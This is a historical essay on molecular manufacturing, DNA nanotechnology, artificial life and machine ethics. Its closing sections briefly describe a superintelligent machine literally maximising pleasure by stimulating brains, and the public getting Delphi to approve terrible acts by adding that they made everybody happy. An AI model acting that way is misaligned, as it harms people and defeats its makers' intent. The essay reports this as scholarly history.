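### The 2006 review

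An official assessment went ahead despite the change of wording. The National Research Council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and invited Drexler, who sat on a panel with Don Eigler of IBM, one of two researchers who had spelled out "IBM" in individual xenon atoms in 1990. According to Keiper's *Molecules, machines and miracles* (2005), Eigler called molecular manufacturing "speculation", "supposition" and "fantasy".

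The committee quickly confirmed that self-assembly can make materials and simple devices. It also explained that self-assembly alone cannot make very complex devices because the process has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If a product has 10,000 parts and each has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, only about one product in 22,000 will be flawless.

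The committee then chose to consider more ambitious manufacturing systems, including Drexler's. It found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, and the committee compared them to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who analysed space travel by rocket in 1903. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency such systems would achieve.

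With this verdict, the committee rejected Smalley's claim of impossibility without accepting Drexler's numbers. It was more critical of the state of the research. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to make it, so the work did not yet amount to a research plan. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory and the long-term vision. It also suggested small "proof-of-principle" studies that would be valuable in their own right. Such studies could have given the field a shared method, which it lacked.

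### Hostility or infeasibility?

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's study, compared molecular manufacturing with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryonics advocates and Drexler's supporters both sought publicity before doing much technical work, and both disparaged scientists in the fields closest to theirs. Those scientists responded with *boundary work*, efforts to mark a newcomer field as outside legitimate science.

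The cryonics case was more extreme. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, changed a professional society's rules to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Chemists had less direct ways to exclude Drexler's supporters, though some chemists resented the publicity and wrongly suspected that it had brought in large sums of money. MIT Technology Review described the two sides as fighting "culture wars". After one of Drexler's talks, a researcher remarked, "I don't believe in anyone's utopia", although no one in the audience had argued when Drexler said that nobody had given him a technical criticism that stood up.

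Muehlhauser doubts that any of this mattered much, and the order of events only partly fits his pattern. Drexler published his first paper on the subject in a leading scientific journal five years before *Engines of Creation*. But the detailed analysis in *Nanosystems* came out six years after *Engines*, when many chemists had probably already formed an opinion.

Research outside the United States supports Muehlhauser's doubt. The British physicist Richard Jones estimated in The New Atlantis that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was American, and wrote that the quarrel was irrelevant in countries such as China, Korea and Japan. If hostile chemists and lobbyists in Washington had been the main obstacle, another government could have gained a large advantage by funding Drexler's programme. American opinion may have influenced other countries, but technical difficulty,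 or at least the lack of an obvious next experiment, explains more of why the programme stalled.

### Two decades of DNA

DNA nanotechnology had a similar long-term appeal but caught the public's attention much more slowly. The letters of DNA pair in fixed ways, so a designer can write sequences that make strands join at chosen places. Ned Seeman used this to make branched DNA, and then to build shapes such as a cube from the branches. The shapes had no practical use, but anyone who could order synthetic DNA could repeat the work, and later designs could use each new junction as a part.

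Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, date the independence of Seeman's field to 2001, about twenty years after he began. The results that drew in other groups included DNA "walkers" that move along a track and DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long one into a chosen shape. But origami dates from 2006, so it cannot explain independence in 2001. They also cite the start of the National Nanotechnology Initiative as a reason for choosing that year. Seeman's field could therefore have benefited from the programme that passed over Drexler's, whose goal, later called "atomically precise manufacturing", they judge never became self-sustaining.

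Drexler might not have succeeded even if he had worked as patiently as Seeman. DNA nanotechnology is a form of self-assembly, since the strands move into place on their own, and the chemistry of the 1980s was enough for that but not for building assemblers. Drexler could still have put more effort into protein design, which he had described as the starting point.

### Positional assembly in the laboratory

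Eigler's xenon atoms were weakly attached and stayed in place only at very low temperatures. Forming strong bonds at chosen points is much harder. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle that can sense and move single atoms, to trigger every step of a simple organic reaction. In the 1990s, Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois had covered silicon with a layer of hydrogen one atom thick and used a current from such a tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The gaps determine where later reactions can happen, and the pattern survives at room temperature.

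Australian researchers used Lyding's method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. One of them, Michelle Simmons, later founded Silicon Quantum Computing, which builds experimental quantum processors this way. The tip determines where a reaction can take place and ordinary chemistry forms the bonds, so no tool has to carry a molecule and let go of it. Tips already move precisely enough for Drexler's purposes. The difficulty has been making tips with an exactly known shape that pick up a molecule the right way round and release it reliably, which is close to what Smalley meant by "sticky fingers".

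Some chemists have kept the word "assembler" but given up the robot arm. In *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020), the assembler is a self-forming cluster of soap-like molecules that makes chain molecules. The paper cites Drexler's definition of an assembler as a device that guides reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision, but the cluster has no mechanism for placing each part at a chosen point.

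Drexler was right in 1981 that chemists could learn to design proteins, and this first stage of his plan has gone best. Protein engineering got its own journal in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* was published. The term had by then appeared fewer than 30 times in the biomedical literature, according to *Protein engineering*, a recent status report. Biologists and chemists built the field for their own purposes, including new medicines and enzymes. Machine learning has since made it much easier to design proteins unlike any in nature, which *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes as often stable at high temperatures and therefore well suited to building. Drexler's next stage needs proteins that can also grip a reactive molecule and place it where a program directs, which is much harder than folding into a chosen shape.

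## Artificial life, 1987 to today

Researchers in artificial life build systems that behave like living things, mostly inside computers, to find out what life requires. Unlike molecular manufacturing, the field has lasting institutions of its own, with regular conferences since 1987, a journal since 1993 and an international society since 2001. But it has stayed small, and nobody has solved its best-known problem, making an artificial system that keeps evolving new things indefinitely.

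### Life as it could be

The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field and organised its first workshop, at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in September 1987. In *Artificial Life*, he argued that because all known life shares one chemistry and one ancestry, biologists cannot tell which of its features are essential to life and which are accidents of Earth's history. Since researchers were unlikely to encounter alien life soon, he proposed that they make other examples themselves. They would study "life-as-it-could-be" by building systems, much as chemists learned a great deal from making compounds that do not occur in nature.

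The idea went back to John von Neumann, who took part in the Macy conferences on cybernetics. He imagined a machine that floated on a pond among loose parts and could build any machine from a description. Given a description of itself, it could build a copy, but the copy would have no description and could not build another. He therefore added a device that copied the description and attached it to the offspring. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways. For Langton, this showed that one could study the logic of reproduction apart from the material that carries it out.

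Von Neumann worked out the details in a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all change at the same moment, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Cellular automata became one of the field's main tools. At the second conference, in 1990, Langton described how their behaviour changes as a larger share of the rules switch a cell on. Yaeger (1990) explains in *Artificial Life II Conference Report* that patterns freeze when the share is low and dissolve into noise when it is high. At around 0.24, some structures last and others travel across the grid. Langton believed that living things could evolve only in this region, which he called the "edge of chaos".

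Other researchers evolved control programs for robots. They started with many random programs, tested each one on a task such as avoiding walls, and copied the best with small random changes. After many rounds the robots could become quite competent, but the experimenter decided what counted as success and did the copying. A third group wanted programs that copied themselves, so that nobody would have to choose which ones to copy.

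### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known self-copying programs ran in Tierra, a simulated computer built by the ecologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) began with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and the program's descendants competed for space and processor time. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and the most error-prone. It also occasionally flipped a random bit.

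In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks a program. Ray reduced this problem by allowing only 32 different instructions and by letting programs find places in memory by pattern instead of by numeric address. To run its copying routine, a program searches nearby memory for the pattern that marks the routine, much as one protein finds another by its shape.

The ancestor marks its beginning with the pattern 1111, its end with 1110 and its copying routine with 1100. To reproduce, it finds its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves that much memory and runs the routine. If one bit flips in instruction 42, the routine's marker changes from 1100 to 1110, the marker for the end. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine.

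This offspring cannot reproduce alone. But a program in Tierra may run another program's instructions, though not overwrite them, so when the short program searches for 1100, it can find and use the routine in a complete program nearby. It is therefore a parasite, and because it is short, it reproduces faster than its host. If parasites become too common, most of them are too far from a host to reproduce, and their numbers fall until the hosts recover.

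Further types evolved in response:

| Type | Length of Ray's example | How it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Withstands the 45-instruction parasite |
| New parasite | 51 | Gets round that resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Makes a parasite's processor copy the hyper-parasite instead |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar programs |
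| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures control as it passes |

The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger.

Ray also used Tierra for controlled experiments in ecology. He switched off mutation and started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite's. Some predators in nature similarly preserve diversity by stopping the strongest competitor from taking over.

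Tierra was a striking demonstration because parasites evolved from an ancestor that had no parasitism written into it. However, this kind of parasite could not have existed without a rule Ray had written that let programs run one another's code.

### How Avida evolved a complex function

Avida, a later system, adopted Tierra's method of finding places by pattern. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study an old difficulty for Darwin's theory. An organ such as the eye needs many parts, and it is hard to see how natural selection could favour the early stages.

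Avida gave programs extra processing time for computing logic functions on pairs of 32-bit strings. The hardest function was EQU, which gives 1 wherever two strings match and 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. It is the opposite of exclusive-or, which a single perceptron unit cannot compute. Avida's only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. A program needs at least five NANDs to compute EQU, plus other instructions to move the strings around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

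Their ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. The reward for a function doubled with each NAND it required, from twice the processing speed for the simplest to 32 times for EQU. Each population held 3,600 programs and ran for nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's speed. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
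|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations were divided equally among 36 conditions, each of which left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved at least once under every condition, so no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. But EQU never evolved when none of the simpler functions was rewarded, even though those populations tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. Both averages are a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions.

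Because the computer had kept every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could trace exactly how EQU arose, which a biologist with only fossils could hardly have done. In the population they examined most closely, the first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of these destroyed the function. Most of the 35 had evolved earlier, and 22 were also needed for simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's reproductive rate by more than half, yet when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared.

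The researchers rewarded useful intermediate stages, and one could object that this biased the result. They replied that Darwin's theory requires such stages, and that the experiment showed what happens without them. This is a good answer to the question they were asking, but Avida is still limited as a model of life because people wrote the list of rewards. In the population they traced, programs could compute all nine functions well before the end of the run, which left no new function to reward.

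### Novelty that does not run out

*Open-ended evolution* means evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things. Life on Earth is the only known example, and Ray made the capacity for it part of his definition of life. Ray thought Tierra had it. But the novelty and complexity of programs in Tierra and similar systems eventually level off, according to Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?*

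In 2000 the philosopher Mark Bedau and colleagues, Ray among them, published a list of fourteen open problems for the field. Some concerned how life arises from non-living matter, such as making a simple organism from molecules in the laboratory. Others concerned the limits of living systems, including what is inevitable in open-ended evolution, and still others concerned how life relates to minds, machines and culture. Researchers could tell whether someone had made the organism, but it is much harder to say what result would show which outcomes of evolution are inevitable.

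Even recognising open-ended evolution is difficult. Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed tracking how long each component of a population stays in use and comparing this with a copy of the run in which survival is random. A system passes if new components keep appearing and lasting longer than chance would allow. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that his own simulation had passed. But the result depends on what one counts as a component, and a system can produce endless differences of no interest. When Ray favoured large programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. He called the increase in size "apparently open-ended", though size alone does not show that the programs were doing anything new.

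By 2024 the two sides of this work had moved closer together. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) reported considerable agreement about the behaviour that marks open-ended evolution, but less about what a system needs to produce it.

Stuart Kauffman, one of the field's founders, now thinks the goal is out of reach. Living things constantly evolve new uses for old parts, as when feathers that had kept animals warm became useful for flight. Kauffman told Scientific American that nobody can list these uses in advance, so science cannot predict where evolution will go. His argument is strong against a theory that forecasts particular inventions but weaker against building a system that produces them, since Langton had always said that the only way to learn what some machines will do is to run them. But a simulation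 does need to offer its programs enough unplanned possibilities, and Avida's nine rewards were far too few.

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues that organisms made from biological parts are too close to known life to count as a second example, while simulations and robots are too abstract to show what all life requires. If she is right, the field cannot do what Langton founded it to do, although experiments like the one in Avida would still be useful to biologists.

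### A small field with its own home

The field grew quickly at first. By Yaeger's count, about 160 scientists attended the 1987 workshop and about 340 attended the 1990 conference. Later attendance figures are hard to find, but the meetings never stopped. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 15 meetings of the International Conference on the Synthesis and Simulation of Living Systems (ALIFE) from 1987 to 2016. A European series met in the years between. The two series merged into one annual conference in 2018, according to the International Society for Artificial Life. The merger does not indicate growth or decline, because the field had about one major meeting a year both before and after it.

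The journal *Artificial Life* reached its thirtieth volume in 2024, as its editors, Dorin and Stepney, note in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (2024). Its articles attract few citations. Its impact factor in 2020 was 0.667, or about two citations that year for every three papers published in the previous two years. This suggests that the journal's readership is small but not shrinking.

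Some closely related work took place under other names. Lenski's study appeared in *Nature*, and a US government programme on biological complexity helped fund it. Langton turned to Swarm, software for simulating many interacting individuals, which got its own organisation in 1999. In the 2010s Craig Venter's team put synthetic genomes into bacterial cells. This came closer to making an organism than most work in artificial life did, but Venter's methods came from genetics, so the overlap does not show that people or ideas moved into his work from artificial life. The records are consistent with a field that stayed small while some of its methods spread.

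Artificial life's institutions protected the field when its founder left. Langton left the Santa Fe Institute in the late 1990s and has published no research on the subject since, but others took over the journal he had founded. By contrast, von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois had nobody to take over when he retired. ISAL (2025) was already looking for hosts for the 2028 and 2029 conferences, and its permanent committee runs the reviewing so that each host does not have to organize it from scratch.

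The journal and society did not give researchers a common way to judge their work. Scientific American found neither shared principles nor shared standards, and the physicist Sara Imari Walker called the field "preparadigmatic". Symbolic AI researchers could reuse one another's LISP programs, whereas a program evolved in Tierra is no use in a cellular automaton. Teaching is also still unsettled. In May 2026, almost 39 years after the first meeting at Los Alamos, the society held an online workshop to develop shared learning goals (ISAL, 2026).

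Having a home of its own has not brought the field much outside attention either. In *Societal Outreach Initiatives for Artificial Life Workshop at ALIFE2025 (Kyoto, Japan)* (2025), an organiser of the workshop asked whether the field had a "marketing problem", since its influence remained largely academic. The annual conference, ALIFE, met in Waterloo, Canada, in 2026, jointly with a conference on applied mathematics.

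### Random programs and foundation models

Ray wrote his ancestor program by hand because nobody knew how to get a self-copying program to arise by itself in such a system. At the 1990 conference, the physicist Steen Rasmussen described an attempt to do so with random machine instructions. He saw waves of change when he chose the starting conditions carefully, but no self-sustaining organisms emerged from a random soup.

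Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, a group from Google and the University of Chicago, have since succeeded. In *Computational Life* (2024), they filled a memory with short random programs in a very simple language. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. Since programs could rewrite themselves and each other while they ran, a piece of code that happened to copy itself onto its partner would spread. Self-copying programs tended to arise even without random mutation or any rule rewarding them, and more complex behaviour followed.

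John Koza had already found in the 1990s that random search could turn up self-copying programs in Lisp, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a parallel with the mathematician Nils Barricelli, whose much earlier simulations also produced self-copying structures that nobody had designed. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up named after the language, thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos in its acknowledgements for pointing out how quickly self-copiers turn up by chance. If they arise that easily, their appearance depends largely on the choice of language, and the more interesting question is what evolves from them.

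Other researchers have begun to automate the search for lifelike systems, which used to depend on hand design and trial and error. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used an AI model, trained on pictures and their captions, that can measure how similar an image is to a phrase or to another image. A program can then adjust a simulation's settings to bring its images closer to a chosen phrase. To look for open-ended behaviour, the program selects simulations that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones.

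Kumar and colleagues applied the method to five kinds of simulation. They found previously unseen forms in two, Lenia and Boids, and cellular automata they judged to be as open-ended as the Game of Life, a famous example from 1970. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model, which proposes the next target based on what a simulation has produced so far. This approach gives the field a measuring tool it has lacked, one that works on very different systems. But the tool measures the novelty of a picture using a model trained on human images, so a parasite like Ray's, which differs from its host by a missing copying routine, might not register as new.

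Complete artificial organisms are still some way off. In *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, Stepney (2025) compiled requirements from several definitions of life and found that no virtual system meets all of them. She did find significant progress on individual mechanisms, and thinks some existing systems are arguably "partially alive".

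## Early machine ethics, 2000 to today

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that make moral decisions themselves. If a patient refuses a pill, for example, a hospital robot might have to choose between insisting, waiting and calling a doctor, with nobody there to ask. Like artificial life, the field has stayed small and has no agreed way to judge its results. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), published fourteen years after the field's founding symposium, Poulsen, Byford and other machine ethicists and commentators wrote that its research was "still in its infancy". By then researchers in two larger fields, AI ethics and AI alignment, were working on many of the same questions.

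### Can a computer follow Kant?

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the first use of the term "machine ethics" to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published one of the field's founding papers in 2000. In a 2010 interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Allen explained that he had recruited Varner, a colleague and ethicist, because he was not an ethicist himself. Allen had mostly studied animal cognition and had taken courses in AI.

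Allen asked whether a computer could carry out the reasoning that Bentham's or Kant's theory requires. In Bentham's theory, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A machine that followed it would have to predict the effects of each act on everyone, with no obvious stopping point. Kant's theory requires people to act only on principles that everyone could act on, so the machine would have to describe its own reasons and work out what would happen if everybody shared them.

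In 2005 the main American AI association held a symposium on machine ethics, and Poulsen and colleagues credit its participants with setting out the field's philosophical foundations. The following year the philosopher James Moor published a classification that later writers often use:

| Kind of agent | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A kettle that can burn someone |
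| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers made it behave well, but it contains no ethical rules | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose | A program that weighs a patient's wishes against harm |
| Full ethical agent | It can also justify its judgements, and has consciousness and free will | A person |

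Most machine ethicists were trying to build explicit ethical agents. Moor thought robots might someday be such agents in limited situations. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, he distinguished between acting *from* ethical principles and merely acting according to them.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Allen compared ways of building such agents. In a *top-down* approach, programmers write a moral theory into the machine. In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns from examples or experience. Wallach (2007) had traced this idea to evolution, child development and the way engineers adjust a system until it works. Wallach and Allen thought a combination of the two approaches was the most promising, as Formosa and Ryan note in *Making Moral Machines*.

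### How MedEthEx learned a rule

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen tried both kinds of approach. Their first program, Jeremy, applied Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how pleasant an action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that effect was. The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. If an action is very likely to please one person somewhat (1 × 0.8) and somewhat likely to upset another badly (−2 × 0.5), its total is −0.2. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they rejected the theory because most ethicists think it can justify violating an individual's rights for the sake of a greater total.

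They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The team designed its next program, MedEthEx, to learn such a procedure from examples.

MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scored both actions on three duties, in this order: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A score of 2 means that the action fully satisfies a duty and −2 that it seriously violates it. The program trained on four cases:

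| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| Medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
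| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

The program first subtracted the wrong action's scores from the right action's. In the antibiotic case, this gives −4, −4 and 3. Swapping the two actions gives 4, 4 and −3, an example of a wrong choice. The four cases therefore supplied four examples of right choices and four of wrong ones.

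*Inductive logic programming*, a method that learns logical rules from examples, then searched for conditions that fit every right choice and no wrong one. It took one right choice at a time and made the conditions as loose as it could. For the antibiotic, it was enough to require an autonomy difference of at least 3, because none of the wrong choices had a difference above 2. If H, B and A are the differences for harm, benefit and autonomy, the finished rule prefers the first action to the second when at least one of these lines is true:

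- A ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

Suppose a patient with a deep wound refuses a tetanus injection because a friend said it was poison. The injection could prevent severe harm but would not otherwise improve the patient's life. Trying again to persuade the patient scores 2, 0 and −1, and accepting the refusal scores −2, 0 and 1, for differences of 4, 0 and −2. These differences make the third line true, so the program recommends trying again, although it was never given a case with these scores.

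The rule is to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow some harm or give up a large benefit. According to Formosa and Ryan, the Andersons later said that nobody had stated this principle explicitly before.

This was a neat demonstration on a very small problem. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give only 18 possible cases, and an ethicist could have answered them all in an afternoon. A person still had to make the hardest judgement, whether the patient's decision is really autonomous. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledged that the method can learn only where experts already agree.

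### A robot that tried to rescue others

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a small wheeled robot a way to predict consequences rather than score duties. The robot moved around an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot stood in for a human who could not see the hole. Twice a second, a simulator predicted the next ten seconds for each of about 30 places the first robot could go.

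A simplified version with four actions shows how the robot chose. Danger runs from 0, which is safe, to 10, which is fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the human reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

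If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human, which here means causing a minor collision.

The robot saved a single "human" in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. It saved nobody in the other 14 or so runs. In one of these, it tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. Its successes were often due to small accidental differences in timing, which led the simulator to detect one danger before the other.

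The failures came more from the control software than from a moral dilemma, since even an arbitrary tie-breaking rule might have saved more. Critics of the experiment said the robot needed to be more capable rather than more ethical. Formosa and Ryan reply that a better robot would still meet situations in which it could not save everyone. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* says that the robot's ethics are based on consequences because a simulator can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

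Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had put even limited moral principles into real robots, the Andersons' and Winfield's own.

### Why the field stayed small

The best figures come from *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), in which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues looked for every paper that described an explicitly ethical machine in enough detail to build one. They found 49 papers and 48 machines. The earliest paper dates from 1994, so researchers produced about two machines a year. This is a slight undercount, because the survey included only one paper when an author had described several similar systems.

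Other fields grew while working on toy problems, so these alone do not explain why machine ethics stalled. Symbolic AI researchers spent years on imaginary blocks, and neural networks returned partly through small demonstrations. Machine ethicists, however, could seldom build on one another's toy systems. They rarely published their code, and only 27 per cent of the systems could process their input without a person preparing it first. Nearly three-quarters were not designed for any particular domain, so no hospital or carmaker had an obvious reason to adopt them.

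Researchers also disagreed about which moral theory to use. In the survey, 15 systems relied on duties or rules, 9 on consequences and 12 on some mixture, while none used virtue ethics alone. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also found no consensus on the best theory for any domain, or on the best technique for implementing one. MedEthEx avoided much of the problem by using cases on which ethicists agreed. Disagreement about foundations did not stop AI or bioethics from becoming fields, even though bioethicists argue about the same moral theories.

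The lack of a shared benchmark probably harmed the field more. Over half of the papers had only an informal evaluation or none. Anderson and colleagues compared their program's answers with ethicists' judgements, while Winfield and colleagues counted the rescues their robot made, so nobody could tell which approach was better or whether a later system improved on either.

Tolmeijer and colleagues explain why it is hard to agree on a benchmark. Public opinion can be badly wrong, as when many people accepted slavery. Experts disagree, and the law does not forbid most lies. But they also note that people largely agree about ordinary situations, and they recommend collecting typical cases from one domain at a time, with answers that experts in that domain accept. This seems feasible, and it would have given newcomers something definite to improve.

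There is less evidence about jobs, and none of the surveys counted posts. Many of the leading figures held posts in philosophy, computer science or robotics and came to machine ethics from those fields. This could mean that dedicated posts were scarce, but it is also normal in a young field.

The work also required only a computer. Symbolic AI had held together partly because researchers needed scarce machines and had to join the few laboratories that owned them, but researchers in machine ethics had no such reason to gather in one place. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that machine ethicists formed separate clusters whose members confirmed one another's assumptions and talked little to outsiders.

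### Should anyone build moral machines?

Some philosophers and computer scientists thought the field should not succeed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists gave for their work and found none convincing.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue mainly that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home can do good or harm, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, helps with life-and-death decisions, but the human operator makes them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore deny that robots in hospitals or armies will inevitably need moral reasoning. To prevent harm, engineers can add safety features, as they do with lift doors and lawnmowers, or restrict where a machine operates.

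Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubted that machines could be better moral reasoners than people, since nobody could confirm this without already knowing the right answers. If people handed over moral decisions, they might lose the skill of making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, but wanted academic research to continue.

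Poulsen and colleagues, including Winfield and the Andersons, replied that machine ethicists do not all hold the views being criticised. Winfield studies such robots to find out whether a machine can model moral behaviour, and is sceptical about using them in the real world. The Andersons want humans to stay involved wherever people disagree about what is right.

Formosa and Ryan answer the safety argument more directly, by describing three kinds of situation in which a safe machine is not enough. A machine may have to prevent a harm it did not cause, choose between the safety of two people, or weigh safety against something else, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Sometimes it has to decide without asking a person, as when an autonomous car is about to crash.

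This is a good reply to the claim that safety features can solve everything, but it does not show that the car needs to reason. Engineers or regulators could decide in advance whom it should protect. Formosa and Ryan would call a car a moral agent if it counted pedestrians and steered towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. Their opponents could call the same software a safety rule that people had chosen. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call such a machine, though it also leaves open who sets the rule and who answers for the result.

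The objection is a poor explanation for the field's small size. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins published it 18 years after Allen's first paper, and they thought the case for moral machines needed closer scrutiny partly because the work was attracting funding and publicity. Other critics had objected as early as 2008, but nothing suggests that they drove many researchers away.

### Where the questions went

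By 2019 most people working on the ethics of AI were studying human conduct. Poulsen and colleagues call this "by far the largest" branch and machine ethics the smaller one. Researchers in the larger branch ask, for example, whether a program that screens loan applications treats different groups fairly, and who is accountable when it does not. Companies and governments already used such programs, so there were data to analyse and people to hold responsible. A conference on fairness, accountability and transparency has met since 2018.

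The other branch of this history starts with people who worried about machines far more capable than humans. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote Open Philanthropy's study of early fields, and Louie Helm applied that worry to machine ethics. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued that a superintelligent machine would follow any simple moral theory literally, with disastrous results. If its goal was to maximise pleasure, it might do so by stimulating people's brains directly. They thought human values were too complex to write down, so researchers should look for ways to extract them from people, including what people would want if they knew more and had time to reflect.

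Not all machine ethicists welcomed this connection. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) doubted that superhuman machines were imminent and thought machines able to follow moral principles were still a remote prospect. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded the term "Friendly AI", an early name for work like Muehlhauser's, from their search because they considered that work purely theoretical.

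AI alignment researchers later developed practical ways to learn what people want. In one, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and its predictions guide the first model's training. In another, developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. Using both methods resembles the combination that Wallach and Allen favoured, but the techniques came from machine learning, so the similarity does not show that machine ethicists influenced them.

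The Delphi experiment came closer to the original project. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. People agreed with more than 90 per cent of its answers in tests. But members of the public found that it would approve of terrible acts if they added that the acts made everybody happy. Delphi could handle far more situations than MedEthEx, and nobody had to score duties for it, but it had no explicit rule that a critic could inspect.

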